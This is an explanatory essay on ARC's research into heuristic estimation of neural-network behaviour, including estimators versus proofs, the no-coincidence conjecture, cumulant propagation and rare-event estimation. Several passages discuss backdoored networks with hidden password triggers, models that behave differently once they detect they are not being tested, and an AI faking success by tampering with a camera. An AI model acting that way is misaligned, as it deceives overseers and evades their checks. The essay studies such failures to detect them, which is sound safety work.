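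Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. Someone who wants a high estimate can submit proofs of these nine and leave out the rest. The estimator then returns 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Someone who wants a low estimate can submit proofs of the other eleven, which add up to 18, and get 18 + 9 × 4.5 = 58.5. Every proof in both sets is correct, yet both estimates are further from the true total of 78 than the original guess was.

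The same selection does not mislead a prover. A prover can show from the nine high digits that the sum is between 60 and 159, and from the eleven low digits that it is between 18 and 99. Both ranges are wide, but both contain the true sum, 78.

Choosing or training a network to have a low estimate can also make the estimate too low. ARC hopes eventually to estimate a model's chance of catastrophic failure, and to keep training the model until the estimate is acceptably small. This training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, whether or not it lowers the real risk. Suppose 100 candidate networks have the same true failure rate, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero. The lowest estimate will be about 2.5 standard deviations too low, on average. If each network instead had a proved upper bound on its failure rate, the lowest bound would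 still be valid. ARC recognises the problem, and its plan calls for an estimator that is robust to adversaries.

Proofs can withstand this kind of pressure because they are sound, meaning that a correct checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. An estimate needs a substitute for soundness. ARC has tried putting conditions on the estimator's errors and has conjectured that surprising behaviour always has an explanation.

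### Errors that the estimator can't predict

Christiano, Hilton and their colleagues start from the principle that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it already has show that an estimate is probably 3 too low, it should have added 3. Likewise, a person who expects new evidence to raise their estimate should raise it now.

The simplest formal version is iterated estimation:

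G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Here Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set taken from it. The inner estimate uses all of Π. The outer estimate predicts the inner one from Π′ alone, and it should equal the present estimate of Y.

In the digit example, let Π contain the proof for √101 and let Π′ be empty. The digit d could be anything from 0 to 9, so the proof would move the estimate to 85.5 + d, a value from 85.5 to 94.5. These ten possible values average 90, which is the estimate without the proof.

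An estimator can meet this condition and still handle evidence badly. Suppose it reacts twice as strongly as it should to the new digit, and returns 81 + 2d. The ten possible values again average 90, but the estimate now tends to be too high when d is high and too low when d is low. Error orthogonality rules this out:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

Π₁ and Π₂ can be any subsets of the arguments in Π. The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The second is an estimate of another quantity X, based on arguments the estimator already has. If their product didn't average zero, one could use the estimate of X to correct the estimate of Y. When X is the digit for √101 and Π₂ is empty, the product averages −8.25 for the estimator that overreacts and 0 for the sensible one.

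Neither condition prevents people from choosing which arguments to present. Before reading the nine proofs of high digits, the estimator should expect its estimate to stay at 90, because it treats those digits as unknown. Nothing in the proofs shows that someone chose them for their high digits.

The conditions also have problems. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that detects questions about its own output and returns the required answer. And because both conditions refer to the estimator's estimates of its own output, they give little guidance on how to design an estimator.

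### Errors averaged over many problems

The same paper therefore tries a condition on real errors, called accuracy. Take a probability distribution over problems Y, an estimator f, and a quantity X that is easy to calculate for each problem. The estimator is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

where E is the average over the distribution. When X is always 1, this means that f is right on average. When X is the estimate itself, it means that scaling all the estimates up or down wouldn't improve them. In general, it means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate can't reduce the expected squared error.

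For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with average 0 and variance 1. The estimator f = 3b is right on average, and scaling it wouldn't reduce its mean squared error. But it ignores a, so its error is 2a. The average of 2a · a is 2 instead of 0, so f is not a-accurate.

This is closer to what people want from an assurance, because it concerns how the estimator really performs. It becomes difficult when an estimator has to combine several arguments and be accurate with respect to all of them.

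Christiano, Hilton and their colleagues studied this for the average product of jointly normal variables, which follow bell curves and may be correlated. For four such variables with average zero, a classical theorem gives

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃

where Σ₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂, and so on. There is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Four variables have only three pairings, but twenty have 654,729,075. In general, an efficient argument can add up the terms for only some of the pairings.

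Suppose two arguments each cover 100 pairings, and the covariances are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If the arguments share no pairings, the estimator should add their totals. If they cover exactly the same pairings, it should average them. If they share 50, the best linear combination adds two-thirds of each total. The right weights depend on the overlap, and the paper proves that calculating the overlap is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

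A more complicated way of combining the arguments might avoid the problem, but the paper conjectures that no efficient one exists. It gives a randomised method for approximate accuracy, but establishes its efficiency only for arguments that don't overlap too much.

The other test case was the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant except that it adds every term instead of subtracting half of them, so a matrix of positive numbers always has a positive permanent. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Linear regression on three simple predictors produced an accurate estimator, but it sometimes returned a negative number for a matrix of positive numbers. A natural alternative built from the same predictors avoided this mistake but wasn't accurate.

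For anyone who wants an assurance, the negative permanents are the more worrying result. Regression finds the weights that work best over the whole distribution, even if they give an absurd answer for a particular matrix. Someone deciding whether to deploy a network needs a sensible estimate for that network, not just good average performance over many others. The authors concluded that accuracy was unlikely to be the right way to make their principle precise, and left open what would be.

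### Whether surprising facts always have reasons

ARC's other idea is to search thoroughly for an argument that would correct the estimate. Finding none would be evidence that the estimate is about right. This reasoning assumes that surprising facts always have explanations. If a network fails far more often than the best known explanation predicts, the gap is a surprising fact, so under that assumption some argument exists that would explain the gap and correct the estimate.

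ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) credits the no-coincidence principle to the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect someone to be able to explain it. In one real case, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, although the proof ARC mentions assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

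The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than chance would predict. Hilton measures how surprising a coincidence is by how many bits it takes to specify. Ten bits are enough to specify any one of about 1,000 possible coincidences. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will, and under the principle those ten need not happen for a reason.

To make the principle precise, ARC uses reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that there is a verifier V, a program that runs in polynomial time and takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

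- Whenever P(C) is true, some π, with a length polynomial in the size of C, makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π makes V accept.

P(C) would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved randomly. When n is 10, the circuit has 30 input bits, and about a million (2²⁰) of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect 1,024 violations. The chance of no violations is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for simple reasons. For instance, if a circuit flips every bit, any input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

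ARC settled on this property after trying a simpler one, that a circuit outputs 1 on every input. A verifier could do well on that one without an explanation, by running the circuit on a few random inputs. For large n, violations of P(C) can be too rare to find by sampling, so the verifier needs other evidence.

ARC needs something like this conjecture because it wants complete explanations of neural networks. A trained network makes far smaller errors on its training data than a random one would. This is a surprising fact about its weights, and ARC's plan assumes that it has an explanation. ARC says it might lose faith in this assumption and change its research direction if the conjecture is false.

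Even a verifier that met the conjecture's terms would provide only weak assurance. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The expected number of violations is about 1, so the property holds with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier has to accept every circuit of this kind that has the property. If it can't distinguish those circuits from the rest, it will accept the other 63% too. Its acceptance therefore shows that the property is plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

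The 1% limit on mistakes also applies to random circuits, so training or an attacker could produce the kind of circuit that the verifier gets wrong. Requiring the verifier to make no mistakes would remove both problems, but ARC notes that the conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

### From random circuits to random networks

To state a similar conjecture for neural networks, one has to know what would count as a coincidence in a random network. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when very wide networks with random weights behave like random functions, whose outputs on different inputs are independent. The answer depends on the activation function σ, the step that each neuron applies to its total input. With suitably scaled weights, outputs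 on different inputs become nearly independent in deep networks exactly when σ is non-linear and

E[σ(z)] = 0

where z follows a standard bell curve.

The reason is the way the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer. Dunbar and Aaronson write the new correlation as a power series in the old one, with a constant term proportional to the square of σ's average. If that average isn't zero, even unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer. ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0, has a positive average. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 at one layer, ReLU raises it to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over the next three, and it continues towards 1. Subtracting about 0.4 from every ReLU output makes the average zero. The correlation then falls from 0.5 to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29, and continues towards 0.

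Dunbar and Aaronson suggest using networks of the second kind in place of random circuits. The property they treat as surprising is that no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. In a deep network with ordinary ReLU, this might not be surprising, because the outputs are so similar that if one has a nonnegative entry, the others probably do too.

The paper takes no position on whether the network version of the conjecture is true. Its result covers only random weights, and for most activation functions it requires the width to grow exponentially with depth. The result helps show which departures from randomness in an untrained network need an explanation, but it leaves open whether short explanations exist.

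Dmitry Vaintrob, one of ARC's critics, changed his mind because of a conversation with Aaronson. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), he recalls spending about three months at ARC on a work trial and leaving unconvinced. Mathematicians use both statistical guesses, such as those about twin primes, and logic, but he saw no reason to expect a single language to cover both.

A full account of why circuits behave in surprising ways would need both statistical models and proofs. Suppose a circuit never outputs 00000. One possible explanation is that its last output bit depends on only three input bits. Three bits have eight possible settings, so a random rule would make the last output bit always 1 with probability 1/2⁸, or 1 in 256. This is unlikely, but far more likely than a random function of many bits never outputting 00000. Another circuit might always output 0 because it checks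 cases of the Riemann hypothesis, which explains the output only if the hypothesis is true.

This argument gives good reason to study heuristic explanations, but much less reason to rely on them. Vaintrob expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the no-coincidence principle to be false or unprovable. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof, so some reasons may never be found. People can also use cryptography to build circuits whose behaviour has a reason that nobody can find without a secret key.

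The point about cryptography doesn't refute ARC's conjecture, which requires only that the advice exist, and the secret key could be that advice. But an explanation nobody can find doesn't help someone decide whether a network is safe.

### A hidden trigger

Suppose a network behaves well unless its input contains a password, and its weights store only the password's SHA-256 hash. Testers would practically never hit the password by chance, and nobody could work it out from the hash. If we treat the hash bits as fair coin flips, we estimate that a random input triggers the bad behaviour with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. That estimate is reasonable for random inputs, but dangerously wrong if the person who chose the password plans to use it.

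The presumption of independence can also fail without an attacker. Suppose a catastrophe requires two internal checks to pass, and each passes on one input in a billion. Treating them as independent puts the risk at one in 10¹⁸. But if both checks respond to the same hidden signal, such as evidence that the model is no longer in a test, they pass together and the risk is one in a billion. Over a trillion uses, that means about 1,000 catastrophes instead of practically none. Neither check would be likely to pass even once in a million test runs, so testing would probably not show that the two are related. A proof based only on the two separate rates would give a correct upper bound of one in a billion.

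ARC would respond that the two checks are related for a reason, and that an explanation that includes this reason will correct the estimate. But the reason is hard to find in the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique would scramble a program so that no efficient method could learn anything from its code beyond what the program outputs. ARC accepts that if someone could scramble a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case.

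This is why ARC wants to build its explanations during training. Someone who wants to plant a password has to put examples of it in the training data or edit the weights directly. A complete record would show either step, even if the password could not be detected in the finished weights.

This reply is more convincing for behaviour that somebody deliberately selected than for a model that chooses its own trigger. After deployment, a capable model might notice an event that could never have happened in a test, and behave differently because of it. The trigger wouldn't appear in the training data. To predict this behaviour, the explanation would have to capture how the model reasons in general, not just list what it learned.

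Watching training also has a drawback, because the estimator then depends on advice it can't verify. Anyone can test a claim that a certain input causes a failure by running that input, but nobody can confirm from the weights that a scrambled part of the network contains no other trigger, because the scrambling hides this. People can accept a formal proof from a source they distrust because they can check the proof themselves. To accept this advice, they would have to trust both whoever recorded the training and the program that turned the record into advice.

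An auditor could repeat the training with the same data and random choices, and check whether it produces the same weights. This would take about as much compute as the original training. A match would show that the training record is genuine, but the explanation based on that record could still have missed something.

ARC is considering advice that consists of programs for recreating the network. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, is enough to reproduce its weights. That program takes a very long time to run, so the advice might also include longer programs that run faster. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to do so would be a serious warning sign.

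### Which facts need an explanation

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theoretical research from October 2023 to January 2025, and left because he came to doubt that its plan could work. He understood that people at ARC usually gave the full plan a 10–20% chance of success, but he puts it at about zero. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), he says it was always a little unclear what would count as explaining a model's behaviour well enough.

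Matolcsi has doubts about the no-coincidence principle even in mathematics. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of that size filled with +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but he reports that he and his colleagues at ARC could find no simple argument for it.

He worries more about facts that a network learns from data. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The reason lies in American history, not in the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept this association as a brute fact. But if an explanation can include brute facts, it could also include "the model behaves well whenever it is tested", and a deceptive model would pass.

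It isn't obvious where to draw the line. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. A search that rewards compact explanations could use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it found any deception.

Hilton replied that the best case for the research doesn't depend on ARC's full plan. He thinks a formal framework for heuristic arguments, developed enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even such a framework would have to deal with facts learned from data. After more thought, Hilton largely agreed that no realistic safety application could avoid this problem. The only exception he and his colleagues came up with was a case where both the inputs and the catastrophe are formally defined, and they didn't find it very compelling.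 He still expects the problem to be easier to tackle once ARC has a working notion of heuristic explanation.

This is a reasonable defence of doing the research in that order, but it doesn't answer Matolcsi's objection. Until someone can say which facts need no explanation, a low estimate of risk could rest on little more than the model's good behaviour in tests.

Another defender of the plan argued that training already makes the distinction, because a model has to learn that "Obama" follows "Barack" as a separate fact, whereas deceptive behaviour follows from its goals and plans. A search for explanations that made the same trade-offs as training would therefore accept the name without further explanation but look for the reasons behind the deception. The response was that training only needs to capture what improves the model's performance, but the search has to explain scheming even when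 scheming doesn't affect performance. This seems right, especially for a hidden trigger that may never have been set off during training.

ARC's later account gives a better answer. It lets an estimator learn about the outside world from samples, because nobody has optimised the world to look safe. The model has been optimised that way, so the estimator has to reason about the model from its weights. Under this rule, good behaviour in tests needs an explanation because it is a fact about the model, while how often people write "Obama" after "Barack" is a fact about the world and doesn't need one. The rule handles Matolcsi's original example, but it is harder to apply when a model works with other AI systems, since people have optimised those to look good too.

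Matolcsi also points out that we often explain events by someone's purpose. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves, even if we don't know where the food comes from. Explanations of what an AI does among people and other AIs will need steps like this. But suppose an AI has to guard a diamond, and the whole explanation of its success is that it competently makes sure the camera shows a diamond. This explanation fits both an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the camera equally well. A proof that the camera always shows a diamond would have the same flaw, because the specification is wrong.

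ARC's proposed solution is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether a good-looking output came about for the usual reasons. According to ARC's more recent account, nobody has yet turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

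## Whether explanations do better than random testing

Random testing is hard to beat when someone only wants to know a network's ordinary accuracy. A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so its average over 1,000 random inputs has a typical error of no more than 1.6 percentage points. With 4,000 inputs, the limit is 0.8 points. These limits hold for any network, whatever its size, and the tester doesn't need to know how it works.

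Wu's estimates for the noisy copies of his max-of-K model were about 2.5 points too high on average, and the cubic proof fell 8.5 points short on ten numbers. Testing a thousand random inputs would usually have given a more accurate estimate than either. Wu also had to run tests to find out how large his errors were, because his explanation came with no margin of error. A tester can state a margin in advance, and it is valid as long as the inputs are drawn at random from the right distribution.

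### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Testing does much worse on rare events. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 only when three independent conditions all hold. Each condition holds on one input in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and it would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see one by looking only at the detector's output. Someone who knows how the detector works can instead measure each condition separately, with about a million runs for each, and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million runs in total.

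Three million runs, a million for each condition, give only a rough estimate, because a million runs produce one example of a condition on average and may produce none. Measuring each probability to within about 10% would take 100 million runs per condition, and the product would then have a typical error of about 17%. The total of 300 million runs is still about 3 billion times fewer than 10¹⁸.

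The whole saving depends on the conditions being independent. If one hidden signal set off all three, a tester could notice this by checking them on the same inputs, because the few positive results would coincide. A weaker connection would be harder to see. Suppose that when the first condition holds, the other two also hold one time in a thousand. The risk is then one in a billion, which is a billion times the estimate, but a few million runs would probably show nothing unusual. The tester therefore needs a reason, based on the structure of the network and the detector, to believe the conditions are independent.

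ARC expects the relevant structure in real networks to be far more complicated than this, and mostly too complicated for people to understand. It imagines an explanation written in a formal language, possibly as long as the network's list of weights, which a program would read to produce the estimate. This differs from most interpretability research, including the max-of-4 study, where the researchers understood the model themselves before they wrote the proofs.

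### The matching sampling principle

In November 2025, Eric Neyman and five colleagues at ARC proposed the matching sampling principle as a standard for such programs. The principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator, given a suitable explanation, can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

In the precise version, a network M with weights θ takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and returns a number. For every network design there should be an estimator G, and for every choice of weights there should be an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. For every tolerance ε above 0, the estimator must then meet three conditions:

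- It takes at most on the order of 1/ε² times as long as one run of the network.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no more than sampling's:
  E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))]
- It is mechanistic.

The time and error limits come from sampling. If ε is 0.01, a sampler runs the network on 10,000 inputs, and its expected squared error is one ten-thousandth of the output's variance. The estimator gets about the same time and must be at least as accurate.

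The context prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer, which was possible in ARC's first version because it had no context. For the max-of-4 model, π could have been the number 0.9992 and the estimator could have printed it. With a context of 100 bits, the network has 2¹⁰⁰ averages, one for each context. No short explanation can list them all, so it has to contain something that helps with a context chosen at random.

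ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts, because some contexts may be impossibly hard. For example, M might run c as a computer program on x. The explanation can't depend on c, so it can't contain the insight needed for every program.

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivial, because sampling meets the other two conditions. But the word has no formal definition. As a rough guide to whether an algorithm deduces its answer from the network's structure, ARC suggests asking whether it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but admits that this is not entirely correct. For example, quasi-Monte Carlo methods run the network on points that a fixed rule spreads evenly over the possible inputs. These methods can avoid randomness entirely, but they still treat those points as representative of the rest.

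ARC believes the principle because it expects any gap between a good estimate and the truth to have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 random samples are enough to detect the difference. If the circuit uses some inputs more than once and this creates a correlation, the explanation can include that correlation.

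Another possibility is that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to give 1 on about 502 of their 1,024 combinations. There may be no further reason for that number. The explanation is then just that only 10 bits matter, and the estimator runs the circuit on all 1,024 combinations. If there is time for only 512 runs, it can assume that half of the remaining combinations give 1. If we treat the outputs as coin flips, its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler with 512 runs. When a network's behaviour depends on many effectively random details, the best method may be only slightly better than sampling, so ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling in general. ARC expects a much larger advantage in trained networks, which have more structure.

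The principle is bold. Wu and colleagues point out that it would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths of their strategies. However, it requires only that a suitable explanation exist. In ARC's second version, a program that watches the training must produce the explanation in about the time that training takes. This version is more useful for checking a real network.

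ARC also tried to find a formal substitute for "mechanistic". In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) describe a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. An estimator meets this standard if its squared errors, added up over larger and larger budgets, have a finite total. Sampling does not, because its squared errors are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have an infinite total. An estimator with even a small, logarithmic advantage over sampling can have a finite one. If such an estimator always existed, people could give AI systems the purely formal goal of finding estimators with a finite total, and hope that the ones they found would be mechanistic.

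In December 2026, Hilton and colleagues reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a closely related conjecture with a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample makes the main conjecture very likely false. Estimators with this advantage over random sampling do exist for some problems, such as estimating the fraction of possible assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods often have the same advantage without being mechanistic, so the formal test would have been imperfect even if the main conjecture were true.

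The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues say it lowers their confidence in the principle only slightly. But for now it is hard to see what could refute the principle, because whether any proposed counterexample works would depend on which estimators count as mechanistic.

### Following a distribution through the layers

ARC has found mechanistic estimators that compete with sampling for several problems with random parameters. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers three of them: estimating the probability that a random point lies on the chosen side of every plane in a random set, counting the solutions of a random logical formula, and calculating the permanent of a random matrix. These problems involve no training, so the estimator needs no explanation.

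The same is true of the random MLPs that Wu and colleagues studied. These networks consist only of layers of artificial neurons, and their weights are independent random numbers. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares random MLPs to the base case of a proof by induction and trained networks to the inductive step, which he expects to be much harder.

Each network has L hidden layers of width n, meaning n neurons per layer. A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies an activation function, usually ReLU. The weights come from a bell curve with variance 2/n, and the n input numbers come from independent standard bell curves. The problem is to estimate the average of each output of one particular network over these random inputs, given its weights.

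Wu and colleagues extend covariance propagation by also tracking higher cumulants, which are numbers that describe how quantities vary together. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the average of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. A third-order cumulant is whatever remains of the average of XYZ after accounting for the averages and covariances:

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z)

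For example, let X and Y be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. The three averages and three covariances are all 0, so someone who tracks only those would estimate the average of XYZ as 0. But XYZ is always 1, so the third-order cumulant is 1. For quantities that follow a joint bell curve, every cumulant above the second order is 0. Ignoring the higher cumulants thus amounts to assuming a joint bell curve, which is a version of the presumption of independence that takes pairwise correlations into account.

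The calculation starts with the inputs, which have means of 0, variances of 1 and all other cumulants equal to 0. It then passes the cumulants through each layer in two steps.

The first step is the weighted sum. Averages and covariances follow the matrix rules of covariance propagation, and third-order cumulants follow a similar rule that uses the weight matrix three times. This step adds no error of its own, but it takes a lot of computation. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 second-order cumulants, 16.8 million third-order ones and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, though many are equal by symmetry.

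The second step is the activation function. In a wide network, a neuron's total input is the sum of many small contributions, so it nearly follows a bell curve. In the first hidden layer, these inputs have mean 0 and variance about 2. ReLU replaces the negative values with 0, so the outputs have mean about 0.56 and variance about 0.68.

In the second layer, each neuron's average input depends on its own weights and is typically about 0.8 above or below 0. The variance of the input is about 1.36. The bell-curve calculation gives an average output of 0.97 for a neuron with an average input of 0.8, and 0.17 for one with an average input of −0.8.

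ReLU also changes the covariance between two neurons. To a first approximation, it multiplies the covariance by each neuron's probability of having a positive input. These probabilities are about 75% and 25% for the two neurons above, so a covariance of 0.1 between their inputs becomes about 0.019 between their outputs. Correction terms use the square, cube and higher powers of the original covariance. Higher cumulants, when included, add corrections for how the inputs depart from bell curves.

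The method repeats both steps until it reaches the output, then returns the estimated averages. It is exact for networks with one hidden layer, because the inputs to that layer follow bell curves exactly. In later layers, it loses the information in the cumulants it doesn't track.

Wu and colleagues have to calculate each neuron's variance much more carefully than the covariances between neurons. In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible, but a neuron's variance does not shrink with width. When they removed the more careful treatment of variances and a related refinement, the error no longer fell as the network got wider, and the method couldn't compete with sampling.

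### What the theorem guarantees

If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its expected squared error is of order 1/nᴷ for wide networks. The basic version takes time of order nᴷ⁺¹. When K is 3 or more, storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the time by a factor of n without changing the estimate.

Wu and colleagues use this to prove that, for a network of width n, their mechanistic method can reach an expected squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling needs time of order n²/ε², because it takes about 1/ε² runs and each run multiplies by matrices with n² entries. The mechanistic method is therefore faster by a factor proportional to n. The theorem requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n² and treats the number of layers as fixed. It covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proof.

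The theorem limits the squared error averaged over random choices of the weights, so at most 1% of random networks have a squared error more than 100 times the average. It doesn't certify the estimate for any single network, because a particular network could be in that 1%. It also doesn't apply to networks whose weights come from training or are chosen by an attacker.

Sampling has a stronger guarantee in this respect. Its randomness comes from the tester's choice of inputs, so its expected error is known for every network with a given variance, including one designed to be misleading. A tester who draws an unrepresentative set of inputs can also draw another, whereas rerunning the mechanistic method after a poor estimate gives the same estimate.

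### The experiments on random networks

Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to get accurate answers for measuring the method's errors. They then compared the method with ordinary sampling on ReLU networks, using the same number of arithmetic operations for both.

At a width of 256, the best versions had about one-thousandth of sampling's squared error in networks with 2 hidden layers, so sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as many runs to match them. With 4 hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 10 to 100. With 8 hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it included fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

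Errors build up with depth because each layer's calculation uses the previous layer's approximations. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree for deep networks. Under this rule, going from 4 layers to 8 multiplies the error of a fourth-order calculation by 16. Sampling avoids this because every run uses the real network. Widening the network would restore the advantage over sampling at any fixed depth, but in narrow, deep networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse.

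The method generally did worse relative to sampling when compared by running time instead of by number of arithmetic operations, though it still beat sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers. Most of the running time goes to a small share of the operations, which the researchers had not optimised. They expect more programming work to fix this.

They also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting the smaller network's weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on random samples. One possible reason is that the method loses accuracy as the smaller network's weights stop being random. Another is that sampling errors differ from one training step to the next and partly cancel, whereas the mechanistic estimate has a consistent bias that can push the weights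 in the same direction each time.

### Events too rare to sample

The result most relevant to safety is about rare outputs. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of their networks so that each output was 1 if the value entering that step exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this value exceeds 3, which is very small in some networks. They compared a third-order version of their method with sampling 5,695 inputs, which takes a similar amount of computation.

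Sampling gives poor estimates when the probability is well below 1 in 5,695. If the probability is 100 times lower, or about 1 in 570,000, about 99 tests out of 100 find no examples and give an estimate of 0. The remaining test usually finds one example and gives an estimate of 1 in 5,695, which is 100 times too high. The root-mean-square relative error is about 1,000%, compared with 100% for always guessing 0.

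At these probabilities, the mechanistic method's relative error was under 30%. It beat every alternative down to a probability of about 1 in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. For rarer events, no method did much better than guessing 0. That guess scores well in this comparison, but it is useless to someone who wants to know whether a catastrophe is possible.

Two of the alternatives combined sampling with an explanation. Both used random inputs to measure the averages and variances just before the last step, then calculated how often values drawn from a bell curve with those averages and variances would exceed 3. One also measured third-order cumulants and corrected for them. Both beat plain sampling, and the one that used third-order cumulants did better. This suggests that some of the advantage comes from knowing how the last step works, even when the other numbers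 come from samples. The fully mechanistic method did better still, because it calculated the third-order cumulants more accurately than sampling could measure them.

Smarter sampling can also estimate how often rare events occur. In *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation on small language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, tests such inputs more often than they would naturally occur, and corrects for this when calculating the probability. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs and uses it to estimate how often more extreme values would occur.

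Importance sampling can require far fewer runs than plain sampling. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer only when the prompt begins with a certain word. One prompt in a million begins with that word, and half of those prompts get the harmful answer. A tester who knows this can run 1,000 prompts that all begin with the word, see about 500 harmful answers, and divide the observed rate by a million. The estimate is about 1 in 2 million, with a typical relative error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need about 2 billion runs for the same precision.

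However, the search has to find the dangerous inputs. If another word causes the same harm and the search misses it, the estimate will probably be too low. A search would also be very unlikely to find a password whose hash is stored in a network's weights. Activation extrapolation might fail there too, because the network's activations on ordinary inputs may show no sign of the password.

The language-model result is in one way closer to what people need than the random-MLP result, because the language models were trained. It is evidence against a fairly simple kind of extrapolation. Wu and colleagues say this extrapolation shares features with their own method, but it doesn't follow a distribution through every layer.

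ARC hopes to estimate the risk of a catastrophe without seeing any examples of one. Training a network to lower that estimate could reduce a risk that ordinary training misses, because an event that never appears in the samples does not affect the measured loss.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate its average outputs within a fixed compute budget (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The contest, which ARC ran with AIcrowd, allowed any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling, although it acknowledged that its own methods broke down in deep networks.

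The score is the squared error in the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum share so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little of the budget. After a warm-up round with 8 layers, AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the depth to 32 and kept the width at 256. The budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs.

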